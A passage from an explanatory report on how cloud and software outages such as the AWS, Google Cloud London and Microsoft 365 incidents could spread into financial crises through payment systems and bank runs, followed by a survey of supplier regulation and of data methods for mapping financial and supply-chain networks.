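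Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for ending it. At 11:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines. Every server had a lease again by 12:28, three hours after the fault that caused the collapse had ended.

Customers still could not start new virtual computers reliably, because their network settings were arriving late. This disrupted AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers and drop any that fail regular tests. New machines failed the tests until their settings arrived, and results flipped back and forth, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring working capacity. Engineers turned off part of this automatic removal at 16:36. The incident ended at 21:20, more than 14 hours after it began.

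Amazon did not publish a count of affected customers. Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects complaints about outages, counted more than 17 million reports. Some people file several reports and most file none, so this figure does not measure how many people were affected.

### Google Cloud in London, 20 October 2026

Google divides a region such as London into zones, which are meant to fail independently so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone goes down. At 07:08 local time on 20 October 2026, a power failure took down one of the London zones. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), a running log of the incident, shows that some services in the rest of the region also had errors and network problems. Google did not explain in its updates that morning why the problems had spread.

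The Google Cloud outage in London lasted 7 hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 Google products (EconoTimes, *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region*, 2026). *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reported disrupted card payments at Revolut, an app-based bank, and problems for customers of Lloyds Bank, the delivery firm DPD and the property website Rightmove. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks, public sector* reported that the outage also affected public-sector websites. Revolut also listed 27 services as partly unavailable in Singapore.

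| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 | Google Cloud London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Faulty configuration file | Deleted DNS addresses | Power failure in one zone |
| Spread | Same file sent to every customer at once | DynamoDB to EC2 to load balancers | From one zone to some services across the region |
| Duration | 78 minutes until withdrawal, days to repair | 14½ hours | 7 hours 52 minutes |
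| Number affected | 8.5 million computers | Over 17 million user reports | 38 Google products |

Power came back first, then basic infrastructure, then the services built on it. This is the expected order when nothing else is keeping the system down, and nothing in Google's updates suggests a metastable failure.

### The outages of November 2026

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's outage, which cut off email and other Microsoft 365 services for millions of users, is the best documented. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in the Windows software on the gateway servers through which customers reach their mail. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft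 considers this combination normal, and it would have done no harm without the defect.

Under this load the servers began to freeze. Automatic systems moved the traffic to servers that still worked, which then froze too, much as a power line can fail when it takes over a neighbouring line's load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, reports that more than 80 percent of the servers failed in under two hours. Waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as engineers restarted it. Because the defect was still on the servers, this only resembled a metastable failure, in which the overload continues after the original fault has cleared. Engineers had to remove the defect and bring the servers back in batches, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, as 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) records.

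On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped takeoffs across the United States. The agency said a newly installed router had overwhelmed its communications network (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure caused nationwide ground*). Hochstein still treats the router explanation as a hypothesis. Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, went down the same day because its backup site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update for its outage on the 17th. The National Security Agency's internal network slowed down after a software patch.

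Hochstein could not find out what caused the outages at Anthropic, United Airlines or Marriott. He also notes reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress the outages came from work to fix security flaws, but only the agency's own outage has a reported link to such work. There is no evidence that all nine outages had a single cause.

### Counting who depends on whom

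Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Synergy Research Group estimated that in mid-2025 Amazon had about 30 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These three shares contribute 1,469 to the index, and the other providers are too small to add much. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure the cloud market is only moderately concentrated.

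Market share is a poor guide to the damage an outage would do. It measures spending, but the damage depends on what the affected customers do and how quickly they can switch to an alternative. The CrowdStrike crash affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers but still grounded flights. Market share can also overstate the damage, because an outage may affect only part of a provider's service, as when the London power failure took down one zone of Google's cloud.

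Another method is to count how many institutions use the same supplier. The British Treasury reported in 2022 that over 65 percent of UK firms had used the same four cloud providers in 2020. Such counts usually come from the firms' own contracts, which name the supplier but not the supplier's suppliers.

Suppose four of ten banks run on cloud X, three on Y and three on Z. The three banks on Y check their customers' passwords through a small security firm that runs on X, so an outage at X stops seven banks, not just the four that run on it. The concentration index computed from the banks' own contracts is 3,400 with or without this dependency. A bank that pays for Y as a backup in case X fails gets no protection if it uses the same security firm.

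In 2020 Aqsa Kashaf, Vyas Sekar and Yuvraj Agarwal studied the 100,000 most popular websites and found that 89 percent critically depended on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or the certificates that prove a site's identity. Some small companies supported far more websites than they served directly, because a larger supplier relied on them. Researchers can trace these links from outside because browsers use them openly, but they cannot see which cloud a payroll company runs on, or whether a program in one country calls a database in another. Suppliers may treat such details as confidential and can change them without telling their customers, so even an accurate register of dependencies, like those financial regulators now ask for, goes out of date.

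Dependence on a single location adds to the problem. During the AWS outage, some functions that customers used worldwide, including changes to user permissions, failed because they relied on Northern Virginia. A customer whose computers were all in Europe could have been affected without knowing that it depended on Virginia.

### What monitoring shows, and when

Operators continuously measure load, spare capacity, errors and response times, so they can often see that a service is vulnerable. In the worked example, demand of 700 would exceed the threshold of 333 every day for months or years, so an alarm set at that threshold would sound all the time. The same would be true of an alarm for the weaknesses in the Spanish grid before its blackout.

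Operators could also watch the share of requests that are retries. This share rises when the trouble starts, but in the example it goes from zero to two thirds of the load within about two seconds. An automatic limit can act in that time, before a person could.

Monitoring is much worse at detecting defects that have not yet caused a failure. Before 19 July 2024, no measurement on a customer's computer would have shown that Falcon was about to crash it. A trial on a few hundred machines would have revealed the problem within minutes, and CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages. Staged release would not have caught the defect in Microsoft's gateway software, which had run without trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's laboratory tests used servers with fewer processor cores and different traffic, so they never produced the conditions in which the servers froze.

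Measurements can mislead even during an outage. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* discusses "gray failure", in which some parts of a system classify a machine as healthy and others classify it as failed. InfoQ's *High Availability Is Not Resilience* describes a security upgrade that broke a cloud region's health checks. Traffic stopped going to the region even though it was healthy, while the operators' dashboards showed nothing wrong. In Virginia, AWS's load balancers also mistakenly removed working servers.

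Customers often notice an outage before they learn its cause. Google first mentioned a power failure in its log at 12:12 London time, five hours after the zone went down. At noon, its engineers were still describing the cause as under investigation. A bank deciding that morning whether to move its systems elsewhere had to guess how long the outage would last.

Some engineers are trying to find vulnerable services before they fail. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations and small test versions of a service to predict what conditions could make it get stuck. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which combinations of queue size, traffic and retry rules make a retry storm possible. In one of its simulations, a queue that filled during a burst was still full ten minutes after the load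 had fallen.

Operators can use these methods to decide how far to limit retries or how much spare capacity to buy. However, the methods need an accurate description of the service. At AWS, the failure spread from a database to a server manager to load balancers, so a model of any one of them would have missed most of it. A model of load and retries would also have missed the mismatch in CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers regardless of how busy they were.

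## How a technical failure becomes a financial one

The Google Cloud failure in London affected customers of Barclays, HSBC, Bank of Scotland, Revolut and Lloyds, according to *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026). They had to wait, but their money was safe. An outage becomes a financial failure when the wait causes someone to default or makes people doubt that the money is there. A coupling is a link through which failure in one kind of network causes failure in another, and the main coupling between computers and banks is the payment system.

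### From a stopped payment to a doubtful bank

Banks pay each other by moving reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. Many rely on the day's incoming payments to cover their outgoing ones.

Suppose banks D, E and F each start the day with reserves of 20. D is due to pay 60 to E and 40 to F. E is due to pay 50 to D and 30 to F, and F is due to pay 50 to D and 20 to E. Then a computer failure leaves D able to receive payments but not send them.

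| | D ends with | E ends with | F ends with | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 20 | 20 | 20 | 250 |
| D cannot send, E and F pay as usual | 120 | −40 | −20 | 150 |
| D cannot send, E and F stop paying D | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

If E and F pay as usual, they run short and have to borrow 60 between them, and the one bank with plenty of reserves cannot send them any. If they notice in time and stop paying D, neither runs short, but four fifths of the day's payments never arrive.

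Some of those payments have deadlines. A customer of E may need D's money to meet a margin call by noon. If the money comes the next morning, the broker may already have declared a default and sold the customer's holdings at a bad price. The customer then takes a loss even though everyone involved owned enough to pay.

When a payment is late, outsiders can't tell whether the bank's computers have failed or it has run out of money, and the bank may say little until it knows more. Lenders may lose a great deal by staying with a failing bank but give up only a little interest by leaving a sound one, so doubt about the computers is reason enough to leave.

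Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) point out in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that depositors have less reason to run on a bank that can't pay anyone because its computers are down. Worried customers may instead withdraw from the bank's other businesses, or from banks whose computers still work.

The early steps of this path have all happened. In November 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York, which handled trades in government bonds for other firms, left it paying for bonds that it could not pass on to their buyers. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, damage to buildings and communications in Lower Manhattan left some banks able to receive payments but not send them, and the Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion the next day. In November 2023 a cyberattack on the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest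 bank, left it owing BNY Mellon $9 billion, many times its own capital, until its parent sent money. Each time, a lender or owner with ample funds covered the gap before the institution's solvency came into question.

### A simulated day without one large bank

Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated how far such a failure would spread on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. In 2018 Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and five banks sent close to half of it. The economists took each day's actual payments from that year, deleted those sent by one of the five to simulate an attack on it, and recalculated every other bank's reserves at the end of the day. The attacked bank kept receiving money, because Fedwire moves money as soon as the sender's instruction arrives. They counted another bank as impaired if its closing balance fell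 more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days.

On average, 6 percent of institutions became impaired. These held 38 percent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank, because the largest banks make so many of their payments to one another. Eisenbach and colleagues put the share of the network at 31 percent in the version they published in 2022. The effect could be greater in particular places. In Ohio, banks with more than half the market became impaired on an average day.

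A bank can count as impaired in the simulation and still be able to pay everyone. A bank that normally holds $50 billion, with a standard deviation of $5 billion, would be impaired but able to pay at $39 billion. The simulation therefore measures how many banks would see something badly wrong in their accounts, which is when they might start to react.

In a second simulation the banks did react. Each stopped sending payments for the rest of the day once its outflow exceeded its inflow by more than it ever had in 2018. This raised the number of impaired banks by only about 1 percent, but left 5 to 35 percent of the day's payments by value unmade. The economists estimate that forgone payments could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP. Fedwire carries more than 30 times daily GDP on an ordinary day, so this is less alarming than it sounds, but the missing payments would include wages and suppliers'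 bills.

They also examined the failure of a shared dependency. From regulators' lists, they picked a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, and assumed that all its clients lost the ability to send payments at once. On average, banks holding 60 percent of assets became impaired, far more than after an attack on any one of the big five. On 23 of the year's 250 business days, a group of banks with less than $10 billion of assets each could also have impaired one of the big five by failing together. Supervisors who set their standards by a bank's size would miss this risk.

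No one in the simulation borrows from the Federal Reserve, the most likely source of help, and the attacked bank cannot send even its most urgent payments. Both assumptions probably make the result worse than a real day would be. But the main scenario lasts only one day, and when the economists extended it, the average shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. They also used data from a year when banks held plentiful reserves. Before the Federal Reserve's bond purchases after 2008, payments were about a hundred times larger relative to reserves, so banks had much less to absorb a missing payment.

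A central bank can cure a shortage of reserves by lending. It is harder to help if an attack has damaged the records, because nobody then knows who owes what. At the worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks, the missing payments came to at least 37 percent of core capital, the equity that regulators count first. The banks would lose little if those payments were only late, but some might be in danger of insolvency if the payments were lost or in dispute.

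### Silicon Valley Bank and runs at digital speed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to and took deposits from technology start-ups in California. Its collapse involved no technical failure, but it shows how little time a bank now has once its depositors become afraid.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) calls this the largest bank run in history. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. At Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, depositors took ten days in September 2008 to withdraw $16.7 billion.

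A payment deadline made SVB's situation worse. The bank owned bonds it could have used as collateral for a Federal Reserve loan, but it had pledged few of them in advance. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that SVB had never tested the borrowing procedure and could not move the rest of the bonds quickly enough.

Investors on Twitter noticed the trouble early. *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) reports that tweets using the bank's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March, roughly two and a half hours before tweets using its name did.

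That timing doesn't prove that the tweets caused anything, because people also tweet about banks that are already failing. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by measuring how much Twitter users discussed each bank before the run began. According to Fortune (2023), the data were about 5.4 million tweets on listed banks from January to mid-March. Heavily discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run than others. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the usual weaknesses that make banks prone to runs. Heavy attention on Twitter over the previous four hours predicted further falls in a bank's share price. Attention amplified the risk, particularly when users retweeted widely, but negative wording did not.

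The older explanation is that depositors had good reason to run. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds, which had lost value as interest rates rose. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, and many depositors were start-ups that shared investors, who could warn them all by telephone. Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecorded losses than SVB, but that only 1 percent relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. On this view, people on Twitter were discussing a bank that would have failed anyway.

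Cookson and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of their paper, from June 2023, and found that neither bond losses nor uninsured deposits explained the Twitter effect. They reported a larger effect then, 6.6 points for the third of banks with the most exposure, so the size of the estimate depends on how they measure it. In both versions, the effect accounts for only a small part of the fall in regional bank shares, which was more than a fifth between 8 and 13 March. It is also more direct evidence about share prices than about withdrawals.

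In 2024, Marco Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner provided better evidence on the withdrawals by using payment records to trace them bank by bank. They found runs on 22 banks, only two of which failed. Large institutional depositors drove the runs, and weak banks suffered more of them. But many equally weak banks had no run, and the banks that did were disproportionately listed on the stock market, where investors could watch them. Bond losses and uninsured deposits therefore mostly explain which banks were vulnerable, while public attention probably influenced which of those banks depositors left and how fast.

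Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, said that month that a run this fast could endanger a bank no matter how strong its supervision. A bank with a technical fault may therefore have only hours to fix it and convince customers that the problem is purely technical.

### What officials warned of in 2026

In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". The next month it published a formal warning about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The warning describes models that can find flaws in widely used software and exploit them in minutes or hours, where experts once needed days or weeks (European Systemic Risk Board, 2026). The ESRB expects the same models to help defenders, but only gradually over the next few years.

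The most important part of the warning for cascades concerns repairs. Banks test software updates before installing them, because a bad update can itself stop a system, as CrowdStrike's did. If many serious flaws are found at once, a bank must either leave some unfixed or cut its tests short and risk an outage. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reports that in October security agencies urged organisations to update immediately or take systems offline. The ESRB also worries that one failure could reach many financial firms at once, because they depend on a few AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud companies.

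PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* notes that the Bank of England also reported on this risk. Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers at the end of August that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines. Martin compares this scenario with a worst case in Britain's *National Risk Register*, where an attack overwrites financial records, repairs take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money.

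Customers need a way to pay during repairs. On 1 December the think tank OMFIF and the company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of them would regard a 24-hour failure of their country's largest payment provider as a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Only 8 percent said that offline payments, which work without a connection, were widely available. The rest were split evenly between "none" and "limited or proprietary", according to *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques* (Jones, 2026).

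These percentages are consistent with 24 answers, of which 17 called the failure a serious threat and two reported a widely available fallback. They reflect officials' opinions, not measured effects of an outage. Giesecke+Devrient also sells banknotes and digital-currency technology, so it gains if central banks decide they need offline money. But the shortage of fallbacks is real. Federal Reserve staff looked in 2024 for fully offline digital payment systems in regular use and found none. Cash is the obvious substitute, but Jones reports a warning in the survey that cash machines and delivery networks may no longer cope with a surge in demand. Diakantonis (2026), in *When the lights go out, how will Europeans access their money?*, wants the EU and Britain to develop compatible digital currencies that work offline.

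### The record so far

No cyber incident or computer outage had caused a systemic financial crisis by early December 2026. Tronco lists service disruptions that autumn at the American banks Chase and Wells Fargo, and a possible cyberattack that made a Treasury agency take services offline. These all remained operational problems. Past crises mostly began with shocks from lenders and investors or from economic policy, according to Brookings's *The future of financial stability and cyber risk*.

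Cyber losses have also been small by the standards of finance. Tronco cites a 2024 IMF estimate that put the most extreme cyber losses at $2.5 billion, over four times the 2017 level, while subprime mortgage losses ran to hundreds of billions. If cyber incidents ever cause a crisis, it will probably be by making people withdraw money or stop paying, since the direct damage is too small.

If banks have depended heavily on networked computers for 25 years and the chance of such a crisis is the same every year, an annual chance of 11 percent would still leave a one in twenty probability of seeing none in that time. This record therefore rules out a crisis every few years, but not one every decade or two. Central bank lending in 1985 and 2001 also helped produce it. The chance of a crisis may be rising as well. Central Banking's *Payments 2026* (2026) reports that unplanned outages in central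 banks' own large-payment systems doubled. In another Central Banking survey, more than two fifths of 45 central banks saw more cyberattacks than the year before. However, Martin noted in September that attackers had not yet widely exploited the many newly disclosed software flaws.

Past outages are also a poor guide to what would happen if a large bank's records were damaged, which central banks have never had to face. Central bank lending works when a bank knows what it owes. When it doesn't, Eisenbach and colleagues suggest a bank holiday, in which the authorities close the banks while engineers restore the data.

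### Rules for critical suppliers

Regulators used to supervise banks and leave the banks to watch their own suppliers. A single bank has little power over Amazon or Microsoft and little reason to consider the risk to other banks that use them. The EU and Britain now supervise some suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report serious computer incidents, test their defences and keep a register of their technology contracts. The EU's banking, insurance and securities markets supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, and one of the three then oversees each critical supplier. The overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry faces daily fines of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide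 turnover. Suppliers may decline a recommendation, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set binding rules for the services those suppliers sell to financial firms. A designated supplier must report serious incidents, rehearse its response to severe ones, and map the resources and subcontractors behind its services. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies.

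Under both regimes, each bank remains responsible for coping with its supplier's failure, and neither regime limits how many banks may use the same supplier. The regimes can make a large supplier more careful and help the authorities know whom to call. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the three EU supervisors asked for faster action on AI-related risks in August 2026. From December 2027, a separate EU law will require software makers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life.

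The harder problem is choosing which suppliers to watch. In November 2025 the EU supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include CrowdStrike, whose update had stopped computers at banks around the world 16 months earlier.

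## Mapping the connections from data

A complete map of who depends on whom would help supervisors choose which suppliers to watch, but nobody has one. Central banks, regulators and tax offices each record some of the connections, and researchers have to estimate the rest.

### Who can see which connections

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan registers | Central banks and bank supervisors | How much each bank has lent to each borrower | Most lending by funds and foreign banks |
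| Derivatives repositories | Financial regulators | Derivative contracts and the parties to them | Often, proper identifiers for the parties |
| Payment records | Central banks | Money moving between banks each day | The reason for each payment |
| Value-added-tax records | Tax offices | Sales from one company to another | Foreign suppliers, stocks of goods, free software |
| Public filings | Anyone | Balance-sheet totals | Usually, who is on the other side |

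Loan registers come closest to providing the data that the models of default need. The Federal Reserve collects details of loans above $1 million from the large banks it stress-tests, which do roughly 70 to 75 percent of bank lending to American businesses, according to the FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* (Poledna, Hinteregger and Thurner, 2018) combined Austrian companies' bank loans with the loans between banks. The resulting network includes 50,159 firms and banks and covers about 80 percent of what the firms owed to banks, so it can be used to judge the systemic importance of individual companies as well as banks.

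Payment records show loans only indirectly. If one bank pays another 100 million on Monday and gets 100.01 million back on Tuesday, the two payments were probably an overnight loan and its repayment. Researchers have used this method to map overnight lending in Denmark and the Netherlands.

Governments often start collecting records of financial connections only after a crisis. Mexico began recording banks' daily exposures after the peso collapsed in 1994, and the G20 started its Data Gaps Initiative in 2009. The records therefore tend to cover the kind of connection that caused trouble in the previous crisis.

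### Where the records stop

Most of these records concern banks, but nonbank financial firms such as funds and insurers now hold 51 percent of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises*. Family offices, which invest the money of rich families, usually don't have to report their borrowing. Hedge funds mostly report quarterly and late, whereas the fire sales of 2010 and 2022 took minutes or days.

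Borders are another obstacle. According to the FSB (2025), each national authority sees what a fund does in its own market but often knows little about the fund's positions elsewhere, and confidentiality laws prevent authorities from combining what they know. In January 2019 the FSB began collecting data worldwide on borrowing against securities. By May 2025 only Japan and Mexico were reporting on all the markets the collection covers, and Australia and Canada on some.

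The fastest-growing gap in the data may be private credit, in which funds and other nonbanks lend directly to companies. These loans totaled between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024. The funds also borrow from banks. Official figures put their bank credit lines at about $220 billion, while commercial data suggest more than twice as much. EU rules have no category for private credit funds. A fund has to name only its five largest holdings, and if one of these is another fund, it need not report what that fund owns.

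Two American companies defaulted in late 2025: First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which sold used cars on credit. Their creditors were in 11 jurisdictions, and some banks had lent both to the companies directly and to funds and other investors with money in them. The Financial Stability Board says several of these links became fully apparent only upon default. Markets absorbed the losses easily, but lenders got this information too late for it to help them foresee the defaults.

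Software dependencies are even harder to trace, partly because tax records show only what a company pays for, so they miss free programs that thousands of firms use.

### Estimating the missing loans

Researchers often know each bank's totals but not the individual loans. A bank may report that it has lent 30 to other banks without naming them.

The usual remedy, called maximum entropy, spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow. It starts by assuming that each loan is proportional to the lender's total lending times the borrower's total borrowing, then adjusts the figures until they match every bank's totals. The opposite approach is to find the smallest number of loans that fits the totals, on the reasoning that each lending relationship costs something to maintain.

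Suppose banks K, L and M have each lent 30 in total, and banks X, Y and Z have each borrowed 30. Each lender has equity of 15, and a borrower that fails repays nothing.

| | Loans spread evenly | Loans on the fewest links |
|---|---|---|
| K's loans to X, Y, Z | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 0, 0 |
| L's loans to X, Y, Z | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 30, 0 |
| M's loans to X, Y, Z | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 30 |
| If X fails | No lender fails | K fails |
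| If X and Y both fail | K, L and M fail | K and L fail |

Both columns match every published total. A regulator who assumed the loans were spread evenly would conclude that no single borrower is dangerous, and would be wrong if the loans were concentrated. But the same assumption exaggerates the damage when two borrowers fail, so it can either understate or overstate the risk.

Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, tested seven such methods on 25 markets in 13 jurisdictions where the authorities had records of individual loans, payments or contracts. They gave each method only the totals and compared its estimate with the actual links. Because the data were confidential, each authority ran the programs on its own computers and shared only the scores.

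Which method performed best depended on the measure. The method with the fewest links was generally best at identifying which banks had dealt with each other. Maximum entropy and a variant of it were better at reproducing loan sizes and at ranking banks by DebtRank, which measures how far a bank's distress would spread. Anand and colleagues conclude that DebtRank depends more on the size of the exposures than on the pattern of links.

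Scores for identifying links can mislead when few links exist. In the Italian interbank market, only about 1 percent of possible links existed, so a reconstruction with no loans would have classified about 99 percent of possible links correctly. This favours methods that predict few links, and Anand had helped develop the method that won. The comparison also ranks methods only against each other, so the best one for a given market may still reconstruct it poorly.

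Some methods, such as the one Visentin and colleagues used for European banks, produce many plausible networks instead of one. An analyst can run the same shock through all of them and report a range of losses. Among these methods, one that makes larger banks more likely to be linked performed best on every measure. Even with a complete and correct list of loans, small errors in the recorded contract terms can change the calculated outcome.

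### Supply maps from tax records

Value-added tax gives governments a record of trade between companies. If a Hungarian company reports 270,000 forints of tax on a sale at the 27 percent rate, the sale was worth a million forints. A tax office that collects these figures for every pair of companies has a map of the country's supply network.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used such records for 91,595 Hungarian companies to calculate an economic systemic risk index (ESRI) for each. The index estimates how much of the network's output the failure of one company would affect:

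ESRIⱼ = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ/*S*)(1 − *h*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is company *i*'s sales to other companies, *S* is the total of these sales across all companies, and *h*ᵢ is the share of its output that company *i* can still produce after company *j* fails. If *j* has 2 percent of all sales, and its failure halves the output of a customer that has 10 percent of sales, the index is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

The researchers find *h* by removing company *j* and following the effects in both directions. Its suppliers lose a customer and reduce output in proportion to the lost sales. Its customers lose an input, and in the model the effect on their output depends on whether that input is essential. A tyre factory has to stop without rubber but loses only a little output without consultants.

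The model also assumes that customers can replace a small supplier more easily than a large one, so it multiplies the damage a supplier passes on by the supplier's share of its industry's sales. If a rubber supplier with 5 percent of the market fails, a customer that bought all its rubber from it loses only 5 percent of its output.

Most companies' failures would barely affect the network, and the median index was about two millionths. But 32 companies scored about 0.23 each, so the failure of any one of them would affect nearly a quarter of the network's output. Diem and colleagues call this group a plateau because its scores are almost equal and the scores below it drop steeply. About two thirds of the group depend on one another so heavily that if one stops, they all stop. The rest supply this core, and some are very small. A supervisor who ranked companies by size would have missed these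 small suppliers, although size predicts the index fairly well for the great majority of companies.

A small supplier is dangerous only because a core company has no alternative to it. This suggests the core company can cheaply remove much of the danger by buying the same part from a second supplier.

The plateau depends heavily on the assumptions. When the researchers treated every input as essential, 66 companies scored about 0.42. When they treated none as essential, the plateau disappeared. When they left supplier replacement out of the model, it grew from 32 companies to 743. They had no survey of which inputs Hungarian companies can do without, so they classified inputs by industry.

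That classification also works badly for digital services that many firms depend on. The main version of the model counts all services, including software and cloud computing, as non-essential. If a bank's cloud provider failed, the model would reduce the bank's output at most in proportion to what the bank pays the provider. But the CrowdStrike crash grounded flights, even though security software is a tiny part of an airline's costs.

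### What disappears when firms become sectors

Few countries have maps of this kind. Japan, Belgium and Hungary do, and others could build them, since every OECD member except the United States has a value-added tax. Elsewhere, economists rely on input-output tables, which record trade between whole industries.

Suppose a country has two chemical companies of equal size, one selling only to drug makers and the other only to paint makers. If either closes, the table shows that the chemical industry has lost half its output, and a prediction based on it would be that both drug and paint production will suffer. In fact, only the closed company's customers lose their supplier.

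Companies in the same industry often buy from or sell to entirely different industries. When Diem and colleagues compared 51 Hungarian makers of electronic components, 56 percent of pairs had no supplying industry in common, and 85 percent had no customer industry in common.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, measured the error that comes from grouping firms into industries. Using a larger Hungarian network of 243,399 firms, they simulated the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, along with 1,000 artificial shocks that were the same size for each industry but hit different firms within it. Loss estimates based on the industry table differed from the firm-level simulation by as much as 37 percent. That figure measures the disagreement between two models, not how far either was from the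 actual losses.

Researchers are looking for substitutes where tax data are missing. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data to estimate systemic risk* (2021) treats telephone contact between companies as a sign of trade. The network resembled known supply networks, and the researchers report that they could identify the companies with high systemic risk. Phone records are cheap and available in real time, whereas tax records often reach researchers years late. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from industry data, which nearly every country publishes.

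### Pairs of firms in Ecuador

A ranking of single companies can miss danger that appears only when two fail together, as they might in an earthquake or a war. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, looked for such pairs in Ecuador's 2015 tax records, which cover 86,385 companies and about 3.4 million links between them. Thurner had also worked on the Hungarian studies, and the model is the same except for a survey of experts that decides which inputs are essential.

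Ecuador also has a plateau, but it is much higher. In the model, the failure of any one of 64 companies cuts total output by more than 80 percent. The study's supplement gives the loss as more than 90 percent.

To compare pairs, the researchers divided the damage from a joint failure by the sum of the damage from the two separate failures. They call the result the amplification factor. A factor of 1 means the joint damage equals that sum. In one example, a factory has two suppliers, and losing either one cuts the network's output by 40 percent. Losing both cuts it by 100 percent, so the factor is 100/80, or 1.25.

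They first tested two million random pairs. Only 2,836 of them (0.14 percent) had a factor above 4, and these did little harm in absolute terms. No pair that cut output by more than 1 percent caused more than twice the sum of the separate losses. On average, a joint failure was only 0.71 percent worse than two separate ones.

But there are more than 3.6 billion possible pairs, so the sample covered about one in 1,900. Fialkowski and colleagues then used a faster search that engineers had already applied to power grids. They excluded the 95 companies that were very dangerous alone, then drew 100,000 random groups of 500 companies and 100,000 of 100. For each group, they simulated the failure of all its members at once, so a single simulation tested all 124,750 pairs in a group of 500. If the damage was at least three times the sum of the separate losses, they removed the companies one at a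 time to see whose absence made the damage drop.

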